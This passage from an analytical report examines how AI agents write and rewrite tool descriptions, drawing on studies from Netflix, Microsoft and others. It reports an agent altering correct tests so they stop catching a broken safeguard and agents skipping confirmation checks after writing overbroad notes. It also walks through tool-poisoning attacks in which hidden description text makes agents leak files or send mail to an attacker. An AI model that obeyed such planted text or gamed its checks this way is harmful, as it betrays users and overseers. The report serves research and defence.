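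These shares are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of ten rounds. The rewriting model could also see the rival tools and sample requests. Without either, it reached about 60%, compared with about 80% when it had both.

Sneh and colleagues present their method as an attack, but they also compare it to A/B testing, in which a company tries different texts and keeps the most effective one. An agent instructed to make its tool more popular could follow the same process with no ill intent. In rare cases, when Gemini, the rewriting model, failed to raise its tool's share, it copied the name of a competing tool. The system rejected the copied name because it does not allow duplicates.

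As a remedy, the researchers had the choosing model paraphrase all the descriptions in neutral language before it picked a tool. This cut the edited tool's share from 81.6% to 48.6% with DeepSeek, but only from 73.6% to 63.3% with GPT-OSS. The tool names were not changed, which may explain part of the remaining effect.

### Results on 2026 models

Newer models are still sensitive to wording. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Praising a tool without making any checkable claim increased how often the models picked it, by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. A checkable specification had only about as much effect as a single superlative.

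Praise in a tool's definition also sometimes led GPT-5.4-nano to pick a tool that could not do the job. When a tool's numeric limit was too small for the task, such as a maximum of 3 recipients for an email to 120 people, praise raised the model's picks of that tool from 16% to 51%. When the limit concerned a region or language, neither model ever picked the wrong tool. GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool in 49% of trials when the text included praise, and in 88% when the definition stated the limits in separate fields and left out the praise.

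In a less controlled part of the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to sales language less than the four other models did. It also tended to pick the second of two neutral listings, choosing the first in 21% of trials, while the other models chose the first in at least 80%.

Li and colleagues compared the parts of a definition by changing one at a time. Their five models included GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Changes to the schema had the largest and most consistent effects. Descriptions that explained the parameters also helped, and names mattered less. Among the effects that clearly differed from zero, the median was 3.82 for schemas and 1.48 for server names. Under the choice formula, ignoring position, these medians correspond to a tool getting about 96% and 69% of requests, respectively, when the model chooses between it and two others.

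Changing a single parameter name can change which tool a model picks. When two email tools were identical except that one named the recipient field `to` and the other named it `recipient_id`, the models picked the second tool in 1% to 10% of trials. When the second tool used `receiver` instead, they picked it in 35% to 51%. The models probably avoided `recipient_id` because it suggests an internal identifier, while the request contained an email address.

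Models also favoured schemas with separate fields over schemas that group the same fields into one object. In one task, they picked the tool with separate fields in 93% to 100% of trials. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* reports that grouping the arguments changed task success by at most four points in nine models. These findings are compatible, because a model can use either form and still nearly always pick the same one when offered both.

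A firm requirement can outweigh these preferences. When a request included a CC recipient and only one tool's schema had a field for it, all five models picked that tool, even when it was listed second.

Li and colleagues ran their models with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, so models that reason at length before choosing a tool may behave differently. But reasoning may not make them less sensitive to wording. In the 2025 experiment, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini was the most sensitive of the ten models to claims of superiority.

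### When a model rewrites skill descriptions at Microsoft

Microsoft has a group-chat agent for companies that passes each request to one or more of nine skills, such as web search, calendar scheduling and email. If two skills have similar descriptions, the agent may choose the wrong one. Developers used to fix this by repeatedly testing and editing the descriptions by hand. Zhou and colleagues had a language model do this instead. The model wrote a first description from the skill's name alone, then revised it after seeing requests that the agent had wrongly sent to that skill or had failed to send to it.

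They measured the result with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of requests sent to a skill that belong there, and recall is the share of requests belonging to the skill that reach it. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 100 requests belong to the calendar skill and the agent sends it 90 requests, 76 of them correctly, precision is 84%, recall is 76% and F1 is 80%.

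On 372 test cases, the automatic descriptions averaged 79.2% and the hand-tuned ones 79.4%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The automatic process took 3.8 minutes per skill, compared with 120 minutes by hand. The manual figure comes from one person working on one skill, so the time saved is clearly large, but the exact amount is uncertain.

A single revision averaged 79.2%, the same as up to ten rounds. This agent's descriptions had little room for improvement, though, because the first drafts, written without any knowledge of errors, already reached 78.4%. ToolBench is a better test of repeated revision, since many of its descriptions are bare notes for programmers. There, one revision raised F1 by 4.45 points, up to ten rounds raised it by 4.65, and up to thirty raised it by 5.07.

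In the production test, Zhou and colleagues replaced one description at a time and then scored the whole agent, which can reveal harm to other skills. For instance, one revision of the calendar description lowered the overall score by 2.5 points. The test does not show how the agent would perform with nine machine-written descriptions at once.

When the agent had to search the full ToolBench collection, descriptions tuned for a fixed set of tools raised F1 by only 0.4 to 1.0 points, while descriptions tuned for search raised it by 3.7 to 4.5. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the lower figures cover all 100 tools and the higher ones cover only those with known search errors.

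With a fixed set, the model always sees the tool, so the text only has to distinguish it from a few known alternatives. With search, the tool must first be found among thousands before the model can pick it. In the shop from the earlier examples, the sentence "Does not handle returns" might help a model that sees both `orders_lookup` and `returns_start`. But BM25 matches the word "returns" without accounting for the "not", so the same sentence can push `orders_lookup` up the shortlist for requests about returns.

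Some errors occur because two skills overlap, and describing either one more accurately will not fix them. Microsoft's internal-knowledge and people-search skills both retrieve data about people in the organization, so a question such as "Who works on the Berlin project?" could fit an accurate description of either. A developer could add a sentence that reserves such questions for one skill, but that would change how the two skills divide the work. Zhou and colleagues recommend redrawing the skills' scopes or adding explicit routing rules.

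Their evidence on this point is weaker than their argument. They report that the revised internal-knowledge description improved results on the training examples but did not beat the hand-tuned text on the test cases. However, their results table shows the revised text 1.6 points ahead.

### Names that a model already expects

Small models sometimes call a tool that does not exist because they expect it to have a different name. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, let the model itself supply better names for tools and parameters. Their method, PA-Tool, has three steps:

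1. The model reads the description of a tool or parameter and proposes 32 names.
2. A program counts, for each proposed name, how many of the others are nearly the same. Two names count as similar if the number of single-character changes between them is at most 0.2 times the length of the longest proposal.
3. The name with the most similar proposals becomes the new name.

If the longest proposed name has 13 characters, the limit is 2.6 changes. `check_order` and `check_orders` then count as matches because they differ by one character, while `find_purchase` matches neither. The idea is that a model keeps producing variants of names that were common in its training data.

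The new names reduced Llama 3.1 8B's calls to non-existent tools by 80%. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gain in accuracy, 17 percentage points, on a test of whether a model detects that no available tool fits. Larger models usually gained less, and a few results got worse. In a simulated shop where Llama 3.1 8B had to complete whole tasks, its success rate rose only from 9.7% to 11.1%.

A client can also stop the model from inventing tool names by restricting it to names that exist. On one benchmark, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in choosing tools from 49.5% to 78.1%, while renaming raised it to 55.2%. The restriction had mixed results on another benchmark, and combining it with renaming often helped.

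Three annotators with software experience found PA-Tool's new name easier to understand in 52.3% of comparisons and the original easier in 10.2%. But a familiar name can be less accurate. PA-Tool renamed `ShoppingAssistant`, a tool that manages a cart and displays QR codes, to `cart_qr_generator`, which the annotators rated lower. PA-Tool stores the name changes in a dictionary outside the tool's code.

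### Most published descriptions leave something out

Agents that edit tool descriptions have plenty to improve. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools from 103 MCP servers and found that 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect and 56% had an unclear purpose.

Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six points: purpose, guidance on use, limitations, parameters, length and examples. An average below 3 on any point counted as a defect. This standard is strict because a description can fail just for lacking an example. When the researchers later removed the examples from their improved descriptions, performance did not measurably decline. The 97.1% is therefore a better measure of how many descriptions are incomplete by this standard than of how many mislead a model.

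*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more serious faults among 10,831 MCP servers. In 3,449 servers, about a third, a description gave the wrong meaning for a parameter.

Fuller tool descriptions do not always improve performance. Hasan and colleagues had a model rewrite the descriptions to cover all the missing points. The median success rate rose by 5.85 percentage points, but agents took 67% more steps, and performance fell in 16.67% of the combinations of model and subject area. They built a component that loads the descriptions from a database at run time, so the server's code stayed the same.

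Honest improvements to a server's description can also make models pick it more often. Wang and colleagues compared five servers with the same function and found that one whose description met their quality standard received 72% of selections, compared with the 20% it would have received under an even split.

### Testing an edit together with the other tools

An accurate edit can therefore do harm that testing only the edited tool will not reveal. In the shop, an agent might extend the description of `orders_lookup` with a correct explanation of the delivery dates it returns. In an invented sample of 1,000 customer requests, 600 need `orders_lookup` and 400 need `returns_start`.

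| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct picks of `orders_lookup` (of 600) | 570 | 594 |
| Correct picks of `returns_start` (of 400) | 380 | 320 |
| All correct picks (of 1,000) | 950 | 914 |

A test with only the 600 lookup requests shows an improvement from 95% to 99%. Across all requests, the agent makes 36 more mistakes than before because it gives a delivery date to more customers who want to return something.

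To find this out, the shop has to run the same requests through the complete set of tools before and after the edit, and count the correct picks for each tool. It should vary the order of the tools and, if the agent uses a search program, include that in the test. An agent that rewrites descriptions from usage logs needs the same check, because it can't tell from the `orders_lookup` log alone which of the new requests belonged to `returns_start`. A reviewer who compares the old and new text sees only a true sentence about delivery dates, which looks less suspicious than explicit instructions about other tools would.

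## An agent that rewrites shared tools from usage logs, tested at Netflix

AT-AT (Automatic Tool Optimization from Agent Traces) uses a coding agent to read records of past runs and edit the tools that other agents use. Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026, *AT-AT*) built it at Netflix for the common situation where one team maintains a tool server for many agents but cannot change the agents themselves. The team can change the tools, and each change reaches every agent that calls them.

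Microsoft rewrote skill descriptions for a single agent. When agents share tools, an edit that helps one may harm another, and the team that made the edit may never see the harm.

### From records of past runs to edited tools

AT-AT makes one pass over runs that have already taken place:

1. An agent attempts a set of tasks with the current tools. The system saves the messages, tool calls and results of each run, together with a score.
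2. The system puts these records and the tools' source files into a sandbox.
3. A coding agent named Pi, which runs Claude Opus 4.7 in the main experiments, receives the instruction "Edit the tools so the agent succeeds on more tasks." In the main benchmark test, its first message also contains a digest: the first 4,000 characters of every failed run and of up to three successful ones.
4. Pi looks for recurring failures, reads the tools' code, and edits descriptions and, where the researchers allow it, code.
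5. A program checks the result. The edited files must compile or pass a similar syntax check, and no file outside them may have changed. If the check fails, Pi can try again, up to five attempts in total.

This check does not examine what the new text tells agents to do. In the shop from the earlier examples, Pi could add "Approve the refund without asking for a receipt" to the description of `returns_start`. The edit would pass because the file would still compile and no other file would have changed.

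Pi's instructions require it to keep the names and parameters of existing tools, forbid it from writing expected answers into them, and favor general fixes over ones that suit a single case. But the check, as the paper describes it, enforces none of these rules. It also doesn't run any agent with the edited tools, so AT-AT can finish with a version that makes agents perform worse.

Ravichandran and colleagues do not describe any human review before deployment. Their appendix mentions "accepted" edits, but the automatic check is the only acceptance step in the method. They present AT-AT as an automated form of Anthropic's practice of revising tools from transcripts. A team could easily add a human review step, because the output is an ordinary set of changed files.

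Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a similar service with more checks. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents* (2026) announces suggestions for tool descriptions, based on records of past runs, and tests on a fixed dataset before a change reaches users. In its documentation, AWS tells customers to "review and test" the suggestions before applying them. Strands Agents' *Introducing Harness Optimizer* presents a related open-source library. The library's published results cover only system prompts, with tool descriptions and signatures listed as future work.

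### One clear gain in three benchmark domains

The main test used τ²-bench-verified, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a phone company. GPT-4.1 played the agent and GPT-5.1 the customer. Ravichandran and colleagues ran every test task 30 times with the original tools and 30 times with the edited ones. Pi had seen no records of these tasks.

An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so a higher average may be luck. To check for this, the researchers used a paired permutation test, which pairs results for the same task under the old and new tools. If the edits had no effect, the labels "old" and "new" within each pair would be arbitrary. A program therefore swaps them at random many times and recalculates the difference in success rates after each shuffle. The p-value is

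p = (shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (all shuffles).

By convention, a result with p below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| Domain | Original tools | After AT-AT | Change in points (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 29.50% | 36.75% | +7.25 (2.9 to 12.4) | 0.0033 |
| Airline | 52.17% | 59.17% | +7.00 (−1.2 to 17.5) | 0.2305 |
| Retail | 77.00% | 74.67% | −2.33 (−6.0 to 0.9) | 0.2313 |

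The gains in Telecom and Airline are almost the same size, but the Airline estimate is much less precise, and chance could plausibly explain that gain. Retail had less room for improvement. A model that audited a sample of failed Retail runs attributed most failures to the agent's reasoning, because the tools had already returned the necessary information.

DRAFT, a rival method that rewrites tool documentation, lowered the success rate on the Telecom tools from 29.50% to 25.58% (p = 0.0026). DRAFT was designed to experiment with live tools as it rewrites, but the Netflix team ran only its analysis and rewriting steps, once, on the saved records. The drop therefore shows the danger of rewriting descriptions without testing them, and the full method might have avoided it.

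ToolObserver, the method from *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), normally alternates between running the agent and revising the documentation. When it was also limited to a single pass, it scored 31.67% in Telecom, which was not a significant change.

The main results include 21 comparisons with the original tools, and the researchers did not correct the p-values for multiple comparisons. A strict correction (Bonferroni) would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0024, and AT-AT's gain and DRAFT's loss in Telecom would both narrowly miss it. AT-AT's gain has further support because Telecom success also rose significantly when GPT-5.6 Sol did the editing (to 47.58%) and when Kimi K3 did (to 38.42%). DRAFT's loss was measured with only one set of rewritten tools.

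The evidence is weaker for different agents sharing tools, which is the use AT-AT was built for. In another experiment, the researchers gave Pi records from five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, and tested the edited tools with all five. Average success rose from 58.00% to 59.67% in Airline and from 73.83% to 76.42% in Retail, but fell from 41.42% to 40.67% in Telecom. None of these changes was significant. The clear Telecom gains all come from tools that Pi edited for GPT-4.1 and the researchers tested with the same model.

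### Editing descriptions and editing code

Ravichandran and colleagues also ran a version of AT-AT that could edit only descriptions. It scored 31.17% in Telecom and 51.33% in Airline, well below the full version and not significantly different from the original tools. They conclude that editing code helps more, because code determines what a tool returns, which the agent reads before deciding what to do next.

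The descriptions-only version's lower scores could come from the ban on editing code, from less use of the records of past runs, or from both. For that version, the researchers also removed the digest of past runs from Pi's first message. Pi could still open the records as files, but it probably used them less, since its work on Telecom cost $1.13 in model fees, compared with $10.69 in the full version. In Airline, Pi changed ten descriptions in the full version and only two in the descriptions-only version.

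Other experiments are inconclusive on this question. Telecom still improved in the runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which also omitted the digest, and this suggests that access to code matters. But Telecom did not improve in the experiment with five agents, which omitted the digest too.

In one case, a code edit helped the agent refuse an invalid refund. A simulated airline customer claimed to have booked 10 hours earlier and demanded a full refund, which the airline gives only within 24 hours of booking. The original lookup tool returned the booking date, 2 May, and the agent's instructions contained the current date, 15 May. With the descriptions-only tools, the agent did not compare the dates, accepted the customer's claim, and cancelled and refunded the booking. In the full version, Pi had changed the tool's code to also return the hours since booking, 320.95, and a field stating that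 the 24 hours had passed. With that version, the agent refused the refund.

In Telecom, Pi added a new tool, `get_line_by_phone`, which finds the phone line that belongs to a number. One customer had three lines and had used up the data on the second. Without the tool, the agent received all three line IDs, checked the first, saw that it had data left, and passed the customer to a human. With the tool, the agent went directly to the right line and added 2 GB.

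Both are selected examples, and the second is based on few trials. Agents with the new tool found the right line in all 5 trials, while agents without it stopped at the wrong line in 7 of 30. At that failure rate, agents without the tool would succeed in five out of five trials about 26% of the time.

Pi wrote a complete definition for `get_line_by_phone` and the code behind it. The check on changed files allowed this because all the Telecom tools are in one file that Pi was allowed to edit. The new tool gave agents little new access, since another tool already looked up customers by phone number. On a company's real server, a new lookup could expose data that agents could not reach before, and a syntax check would not detect that.

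### Three Netflix servers and 26 test tasks

The Netflix trial covered three MCP servers that the company runs in production. Dev Tools searches internal documentation and other company sources, Collab Toolbox searches and summarizes workplace chat, and Eng. Context answers questions from indexed engineering documents and code. The researchers randomly split real requests from the previous two weeks into two halves, one for Pi to learn from and one for testing. DeepSeek V4 Flash served as the agent, and another model simulated the employee.

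Pi changed only natural-language descriptions in this trial, and the researchers tested the new descriptions in a sandbox. They do not report that Netflix gave them to its live agents.

| Server (test tasks) | Tasks passed | Content score | Tool calls | Tool errors | Average cost of a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev Tools (10) | 80.0% → 80.0% | 88.3% → 80.0% | 176 → 133 | 15 → 10 | $0.956 → $0.737 |
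| Collab Toolbox (5) | 0% → 0% | 37.7% → 36.7% | 121 → 86 | 73 → 37 | $0.442 → $0.276 |
| Eng. Context (11) | 54.5% → 72.7% | 64.7% → 69.0% | 114 → 76 | 0 → 0 | $0.288 → $0.235 |

Eng. Context's pass rate rose from 6 of 11 tasks to 8. Even if no task went from pass to fail, a standard sign test on the two changed results gives p = 0.5. The paper reports no significance tests for the Netflix servers.

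The savings are more consistent. Agents made 24% to 33% fewer tool calls on every server, and sessions became cheaper. At these averages, Pi's work would pay for itself after 7 sessions on Dev Tools, 42 on Collab Toolbox and 145 on Eng. Context.

But a cheaper session can also give a worse answer. The content score measures how much of a checklist the agent's answer covers, and a model writes the checklist by dividing each task's requirements into three to seven items. A judge model gives each item 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not, and the score is the average. On Dev Tools, the content score fell by 8.3 percentage points while the pass rate stayed at 80%. With only ten tasks, a single bad answer could cause most of that fall.

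Collab Toolbox shows how a score can improve without any task succeeding. The reward that the researchers calculated for each run gives a failed task partial credit:

reward = ½ × (accepted tool calls / eligible tool calls).

The average reward on this server rose from 22.3% to 35.1% because fewer calls returned errors. The agent still failed all five tasks.

The judge could also pass a fluent wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the success criteria from the request alone and later judged the answers. For a question about what a performance metric measures, the criteria require a clear definition and an explanation of how the system assigns a label, but they don't include the correct answer.

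The appendix paraphrases some of the descriptions Pi wrote. For Dev Tools, Pi told agents to search within a namespace (a named section of the company's data) only if they know its exact name, and otherwise to prefer other search tools. For Collab Toolbox, it explained which form of channel name each tool expects and told agents to treat an unknown channel as an access or identity problem, because they might otherwise take an empty search result to mean that nobody had discussed the topic. For Eng. Context, it said that the tool does not search live incidents or dashboards and advised agents not to repeat nearly identical queries.

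These additions seem sensible, and they probably explain part of the drop in tool calls. Several also serve partly as instructions to agents, including on which other tools to use. Whether an agent should stop after one unsuccessful search depends on how thorough its work should be, and here a model decided that for every agent that uses the server.

### Agents that edit their own tools

In another AT-AT experiment, the agent editing the tools and the agent using them ran more closely related models. Pi, running Claude Opus 4.7, edited the built-in tools of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent running Claude Opus 4.5. OpenCode's single-attempt success rate rose from 49.32% to 51.36% on the test half of TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and from 75.60% to 77.20% on TBLite, a lighter benchmark. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance.

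The paper prints the OpenCode edits word for word, and Pi again changed only descriptions. Some edits described real limits that the old text left out, such as a cap of about 50 KB on what the file-reading tool returns. One added sentence passed the automatic check even though it makes no sense: "To create a new file that already exists, use the Write tool instead."

In another edit, Pi removed a warning from the description of the file-writing tool. The warning told agents that they must read an existing file before overwriting it, or the tool would fail. Pi replaced it with advice to prefer the editing tool for partial changes, but the file-writing tool's code stayed the same. A reviewer would have to read that code to know whether it enforces the rule. If it does, agents now learn about the rule only from an error message. If it doesn't, the warning was false, but it may still have stopped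 agents from overwriting files they had not read.

In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the same model uses and edits the harness. A harness is everything around a model that makes it an agent, including its instructions, tools and control rules. The model attempts a set of tasks, and the system groups the failures by cause. The model then proposes several small changes to the harness. The system tests each change before accepting it, both on the tasks that prompted it and on a second set whose records the model never sees.

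If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the number of passed tasks on the two sets, the system accepts an edit only when

Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0 and max(Δ₁, Δ₂) > 0.

An edit must therefore improve at least one set and worsen neither. DRAFT's Telecom descriptions would presumably have failed such a test. All nine combinations of model and benchmark improved overall:

| Model | Terminal-Bench-2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
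|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% → 53.9% | 46.0% → 52.5% | 48.6% → 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0% → 36.7% | 19.5% → 41.5% | 22.5% → 52.2% |
| GLM-5 | 46.1% → 57.0% | 52.0% → 55.5% | 44.4% → 85.0% |

An edit that has no effect can still pass this rule by chance. If each set's score is equally likely to go up or down, that happens about a quarter of the time. The system also repeatedly uses the second set to select edits, so the final score on that set is no longer an independent test. Some gains are tiny. GLM-5's score on the second set of SWE-bench Verified rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one more successful attempt out of 66. The larger gains, such as GLM-5's on AppWorld, are far too big to be explained by chance or repeated selection.

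Most edits that survived changed instructions and control rules, but in some runs the model created helper agents and wrote a name and description for each. For example, Qwen3.5 created `patch_verifier` and described it as a helper that checks whether a code change fixes the failing test. The main agent presumably uses this text to decide when to call the helper, much as it would use a tool definition.

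Self-Harness also records the failure each proposal addresses, the part it changes, the expected effect and the risks. AT-AT's method does not include such a record. Zhang and colleagues warn that higher-stakes changes would need stronger checks than a stable pass rate. For instance, an edit that helps an agent finish tasks by skipping a confirmation could pass their rule if the benchmark did not penalize the skipped step.

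An agent can also update tool descriptions while it works. *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the model a tool called `UpdateTool`. After the model works out how to call a changed tool, it writes a summary of the new usage into that tool's description in the model's prompt. One successful call is enough for an update, as it was for Alita to store a tool.

Continual documentation adaptation (ContDa) applies this idea to a collection of tools that keeps growing. In *Beyond Static Toolsets*, Wu, Meij and Yilmaz (2026) describe a conflict between learning new tools and staying reliable with old ones. According to the *ContDa* code repository, the system handles each group of new tools by inventing user requests, calling each tool, and rewriting its description to match what it returned. It then groups similar tools and adds short notes on how they differ, including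 which to prefer and which to use as a fallback.

The notes address the problem that an accurate description can still draw requests away from a similar tool. Wu and colleagues report that ContDa raised average performance on two benchmarks, with a limited loss of tasks that the agent had previously solved.

ContDa's optional test server first tries to call the real tool, but if the tool does not respond and stored examples exist, a language model can make up a response. A tool description based on such a response reflects how the model expects the tool to behave rather than its observed behavior.

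### How agents cope with an altered toolset

Tools change often even without systems such as AT-AT. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers published as packages. Of the tools in the first versions, 32.5% had changed by the latest version and 22.1% were gone. The main changes were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools. The study does not separate edits by people from edits by agents.

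They also tested 1,869 remotely hosted servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth, when 48% were unavailable. The paper's introduction gives the unavailable share as 20.7%, which is actually the drop in percentage points.

To measure how agents cope with changed tools, Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 modify 123 servers over five rounds. In each round the model chose one of 11 kinds of change, such as adding a tool, removing a parameter or rewriting a description, and edited the source code. It had to preserve the original functions. A second model wrote test cases to confirm that the changed tools worked. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original and modified servers, and a judge model scored how well they completed each task from 1 to 10.

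GPT-5.4's average score fell from 7.23 with the original servers to 6.24 after five rounds, a drop of 13.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 7.22 to 6.18, or 14.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell less, from 7.15 to 6.77, or about 5%. Some weaker models' scores hardly changed or rose slightly. In the three stronger models, planning and reasoning errors each increased by about 35%, but wrongly formatted tool calls and unsuitable tool choices did not become much more common.

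Adding a tool lowered the score the most, by an average of 0.96 points when that was the only change and 0.90 when the model also rewrote the descriptions of related tools to clarify their roles. Rewriting a tool's description alone lowered the score by 0.81 points. Removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13, and removing parameters had almost no effect. These figures are approximate because several changes could affect the same task, and the researchers then divided the loss equally among them.

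In one case, the loss came from an accurate, harmless-looking addition to a tool's description, though the tool still worked as before. The task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The ticket tool's original description said its departure field accepts a city name or a station code, and the agent searched by city and found all the trains. The new description added that another tool can look up the station code. The agent then looked up codes, searched for trains between just two stations and missed the others, and its score fell from full marks to 5.

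The modified servers had passed functional tests, which are stricter than AT-AT's check that files compile, but agents still performed worse with them. A trial on whole tasks, like the one in Self-Harness, could reveal this drop in performance.

Part of the drop in MCPEvol-Bench may be an artefact of how Liu and colleagues chose the tasks. They generated tasks from the original servers and kept only the ones that agents could solve with those servers, so scores might fall somewhat with any other version, even an equally good one.

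Their test with real version histories supports this suspicion. They compared versions of 50 servers, and GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current versions and 6.63 with the historical ones. They treat this as evidence that real updates cause the same problems as simulated ones. But the agents did worse with the older versions, so the result does not show that updates make servers harder to use. It fits the simpler explanation that agents do best with the version the tasks were written for.

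The agents in the main test also had no memory of the original tools. They read the current definitions at the start of each task, so their lower scores reflect a toolset that was harder to use or less suited to the tasks, rather than outdated habits. Adding a memory module raised GPT-5.4's score on the modified servers from 6.24 to 6.71, about halfway back to the original 7.23.

Memory can also mislead an agent if it comes from an earlier version of a tool. *Experience Rot* (2026) compares agents with experience of the current version to agents with experience of an older one. In some of its tests, the tool's definition stays the same but the meaning of a number changes. For instance, a priority of 1 might mean "highest" in one version and "lowest" in the next. An agent relying on its memory and the unchanged definition would then set the wrong priority, although it could notice the mistake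 by reading the stored entry back.

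## When a description written by an agent acts as a hidden instruction

In the train-ticket case from MCPEvol-Bench, a new sentence in one tool's description changed how the agent used a second, unchanged tool. The sentence was accurate and had no hidden purpose. An attacker can produce the same effect deliberately, and an agent can also produce it by accident when it writes tool descriptions.

### How one description affects other tools

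The model reads all the loaded definitions together. With the texts of n tools written out separately as d₁, …, dₙ, the earlier formula for its next action becomes

P(a | W, I, C, d₁, …, dₙ).

This probability depends on every text, whichever tool the action involves. The description of tool 1 can therefore change how often the model calls tool 2 and which arguments it supplies, even if the model never calls tool 1, because d₁ is already in its context. If the client searches for definitions as it needs them, the description has this effect only in sessions where the search returns tool 1.

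In April 2025, Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem by building a server with a harmless tool for adding two numbers and hiding instructions in its description. In one test, the model in Cursor read private files and passed their contents to the tool. In another, the description contained instructions about a separate email tool, and the agent sent messages to the attacker's address even when the user had specified a different recipient. Cursor showed the user that the adding tool existed but did not show its description.

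Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-ITP*, tested a variant in which the altered tool's description leads the model to misuse a legitimate tool with greater privileges, without the model ever calling the altered tool. On 548 test cases, the success rate ranged from 7.4% with Qwen3-8B to 84.2% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Turning on reasoning raised the rate from 28.8% to 69.9% with Qwen3-32B. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

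An altered description can redirect a model even when the model cannot call the tool it describes. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) also tests descriptions that redirect the model to other tools. About a quarter of the attempts still succeeded when such a description was presented as catalogue text for a tool the model could not call.

On 30 June, Microsoft (2026) described how this could happen in a finance department. A team builds an agent that reads the company's vendor database and uses an outside server to check bank details. The team approves the server without a separate security review. A later update adds hidden instructions to the tool's description but leaves its name and user-facing summary unchanged. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent also collects data on unpaid invoices and sends it to the outside server.

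Each step uses access the agent legitimately has, and the analyst sees a normal answer. Microsoft reports that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026. But it names no victim, and the finance case is a worked scenario rather than a real incident.

In all these cases, an outsider wrote the description. An agent could write one with the same effect by turning a lesson into a rule that is too broad, copying text from an untrusted page, or pursuing an aim that its users do not share.

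### A lesson that becomes too broad a rule

Suppose the shop recalls a faulty kettle. A supervisor tells the assistant to start returns for customers who bought one, without asking them to confirm. Each of these conversations begins with an order lookup, so an agent that later reviews the transcripts adds the lesson to the description of `orders_lookup`. The texts below are invented.

| Version | Description of `orders_lookup` |
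|---|---|
| Before | Look up one order by its number. Returns its status and expected delivery date. |
| After | Look up one order by its number. Returns its status and expected delivery date. If a customer reports a problem with a delivered order, call `returns_start` without asking for confirmation. |
| With the condition kept | Look up one order by its number. Returns its status and expected delivery date. If a customer has the recalled kettle, call `returns_start` without asking for confirmation. |

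The new rule changes how the assistant uses `returns_start`, even though that tool's own definition has not changed. The assistant may now start a return for a customer who only wanted a missing screw for a table.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, define this error precisely. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the lesson from a history H holds, and sc(m) the situations that the written note m covers. The note is too broad if

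sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅,

which means that it covers at least one situation outside the lesson. If 20 of 1,000 customers with a problem have the kettle, an assistant that follows the "after" text exactly will start 980 returns without the confirmation it should have requested. With the condition kept, it will start none.

Liang and colleagues tested how often agents make this error by giving five Claude models low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the chore and could write a note for later sessions. A judge model rated 93.0% of the 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction, by an average of about two levels on a five-level scale.

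The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions with high-stakes tasks, such as changing payment details. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in less than 1% of runs. With their own notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks.

Raw transcripts of the same chores also made the agents less careful, though usually by less. An agent can therefore apply a lesson too broadly when it reads a record, even one that keeps the original context. Writing the note often made this worse. In another experiment, agents first repaired outdated software tests and later faced correct tests that had caught a broken safeguard. In 82.3% of runs with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the correct test so that it no longer caught the defect, compared with 0.8% of runs with transcripts and 3.2% with no memory.

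Liang and colleagues designed the high-stakes scenarios to provoke failures, so the rates do not predict how often failures occur in ordinary use. The system loaded the notes automatically at the start of a session, much as a client loads tool definitions, but the notes are not tool descriptions.

Methods for improving tool descriptions can encourage the same error. *JTPRO* (2026) requires a model to revise the relevant description after any error in tool selection. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) turns failed runs into general rules, including rules about call order. A rule about order usually concerns at least two tools, so including it in one tool's description also guides how another is used.

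The closest evidence on tool guidance comes from ExpG, a system that learns from an agent's past tool calls. In *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that ExpG raised GPT-5 nano's overall accuracy on three benchmarks from 70.8% to 79.3%. ExpG puts most guidance into the prompt, but if the same problem recurs often enough with a tool, it adds the guidance to the tool's schema and tells the agent that the guidance must be followed.

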